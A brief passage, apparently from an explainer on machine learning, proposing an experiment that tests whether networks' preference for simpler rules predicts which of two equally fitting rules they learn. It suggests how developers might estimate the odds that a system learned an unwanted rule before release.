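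Researchers could test how far the preference for simpler rules predicts behaviour by training many networks, from different random starting points, on data that two rules fit equally well. They would then count how many networks follow each rule on inputs where the rules disagree. If the counts matched the difference in complexity for many pairs of rules, and in larger models, developers who had thought of a possible unwanted rule could estimate the odds that a system had learned it before releasing that system.
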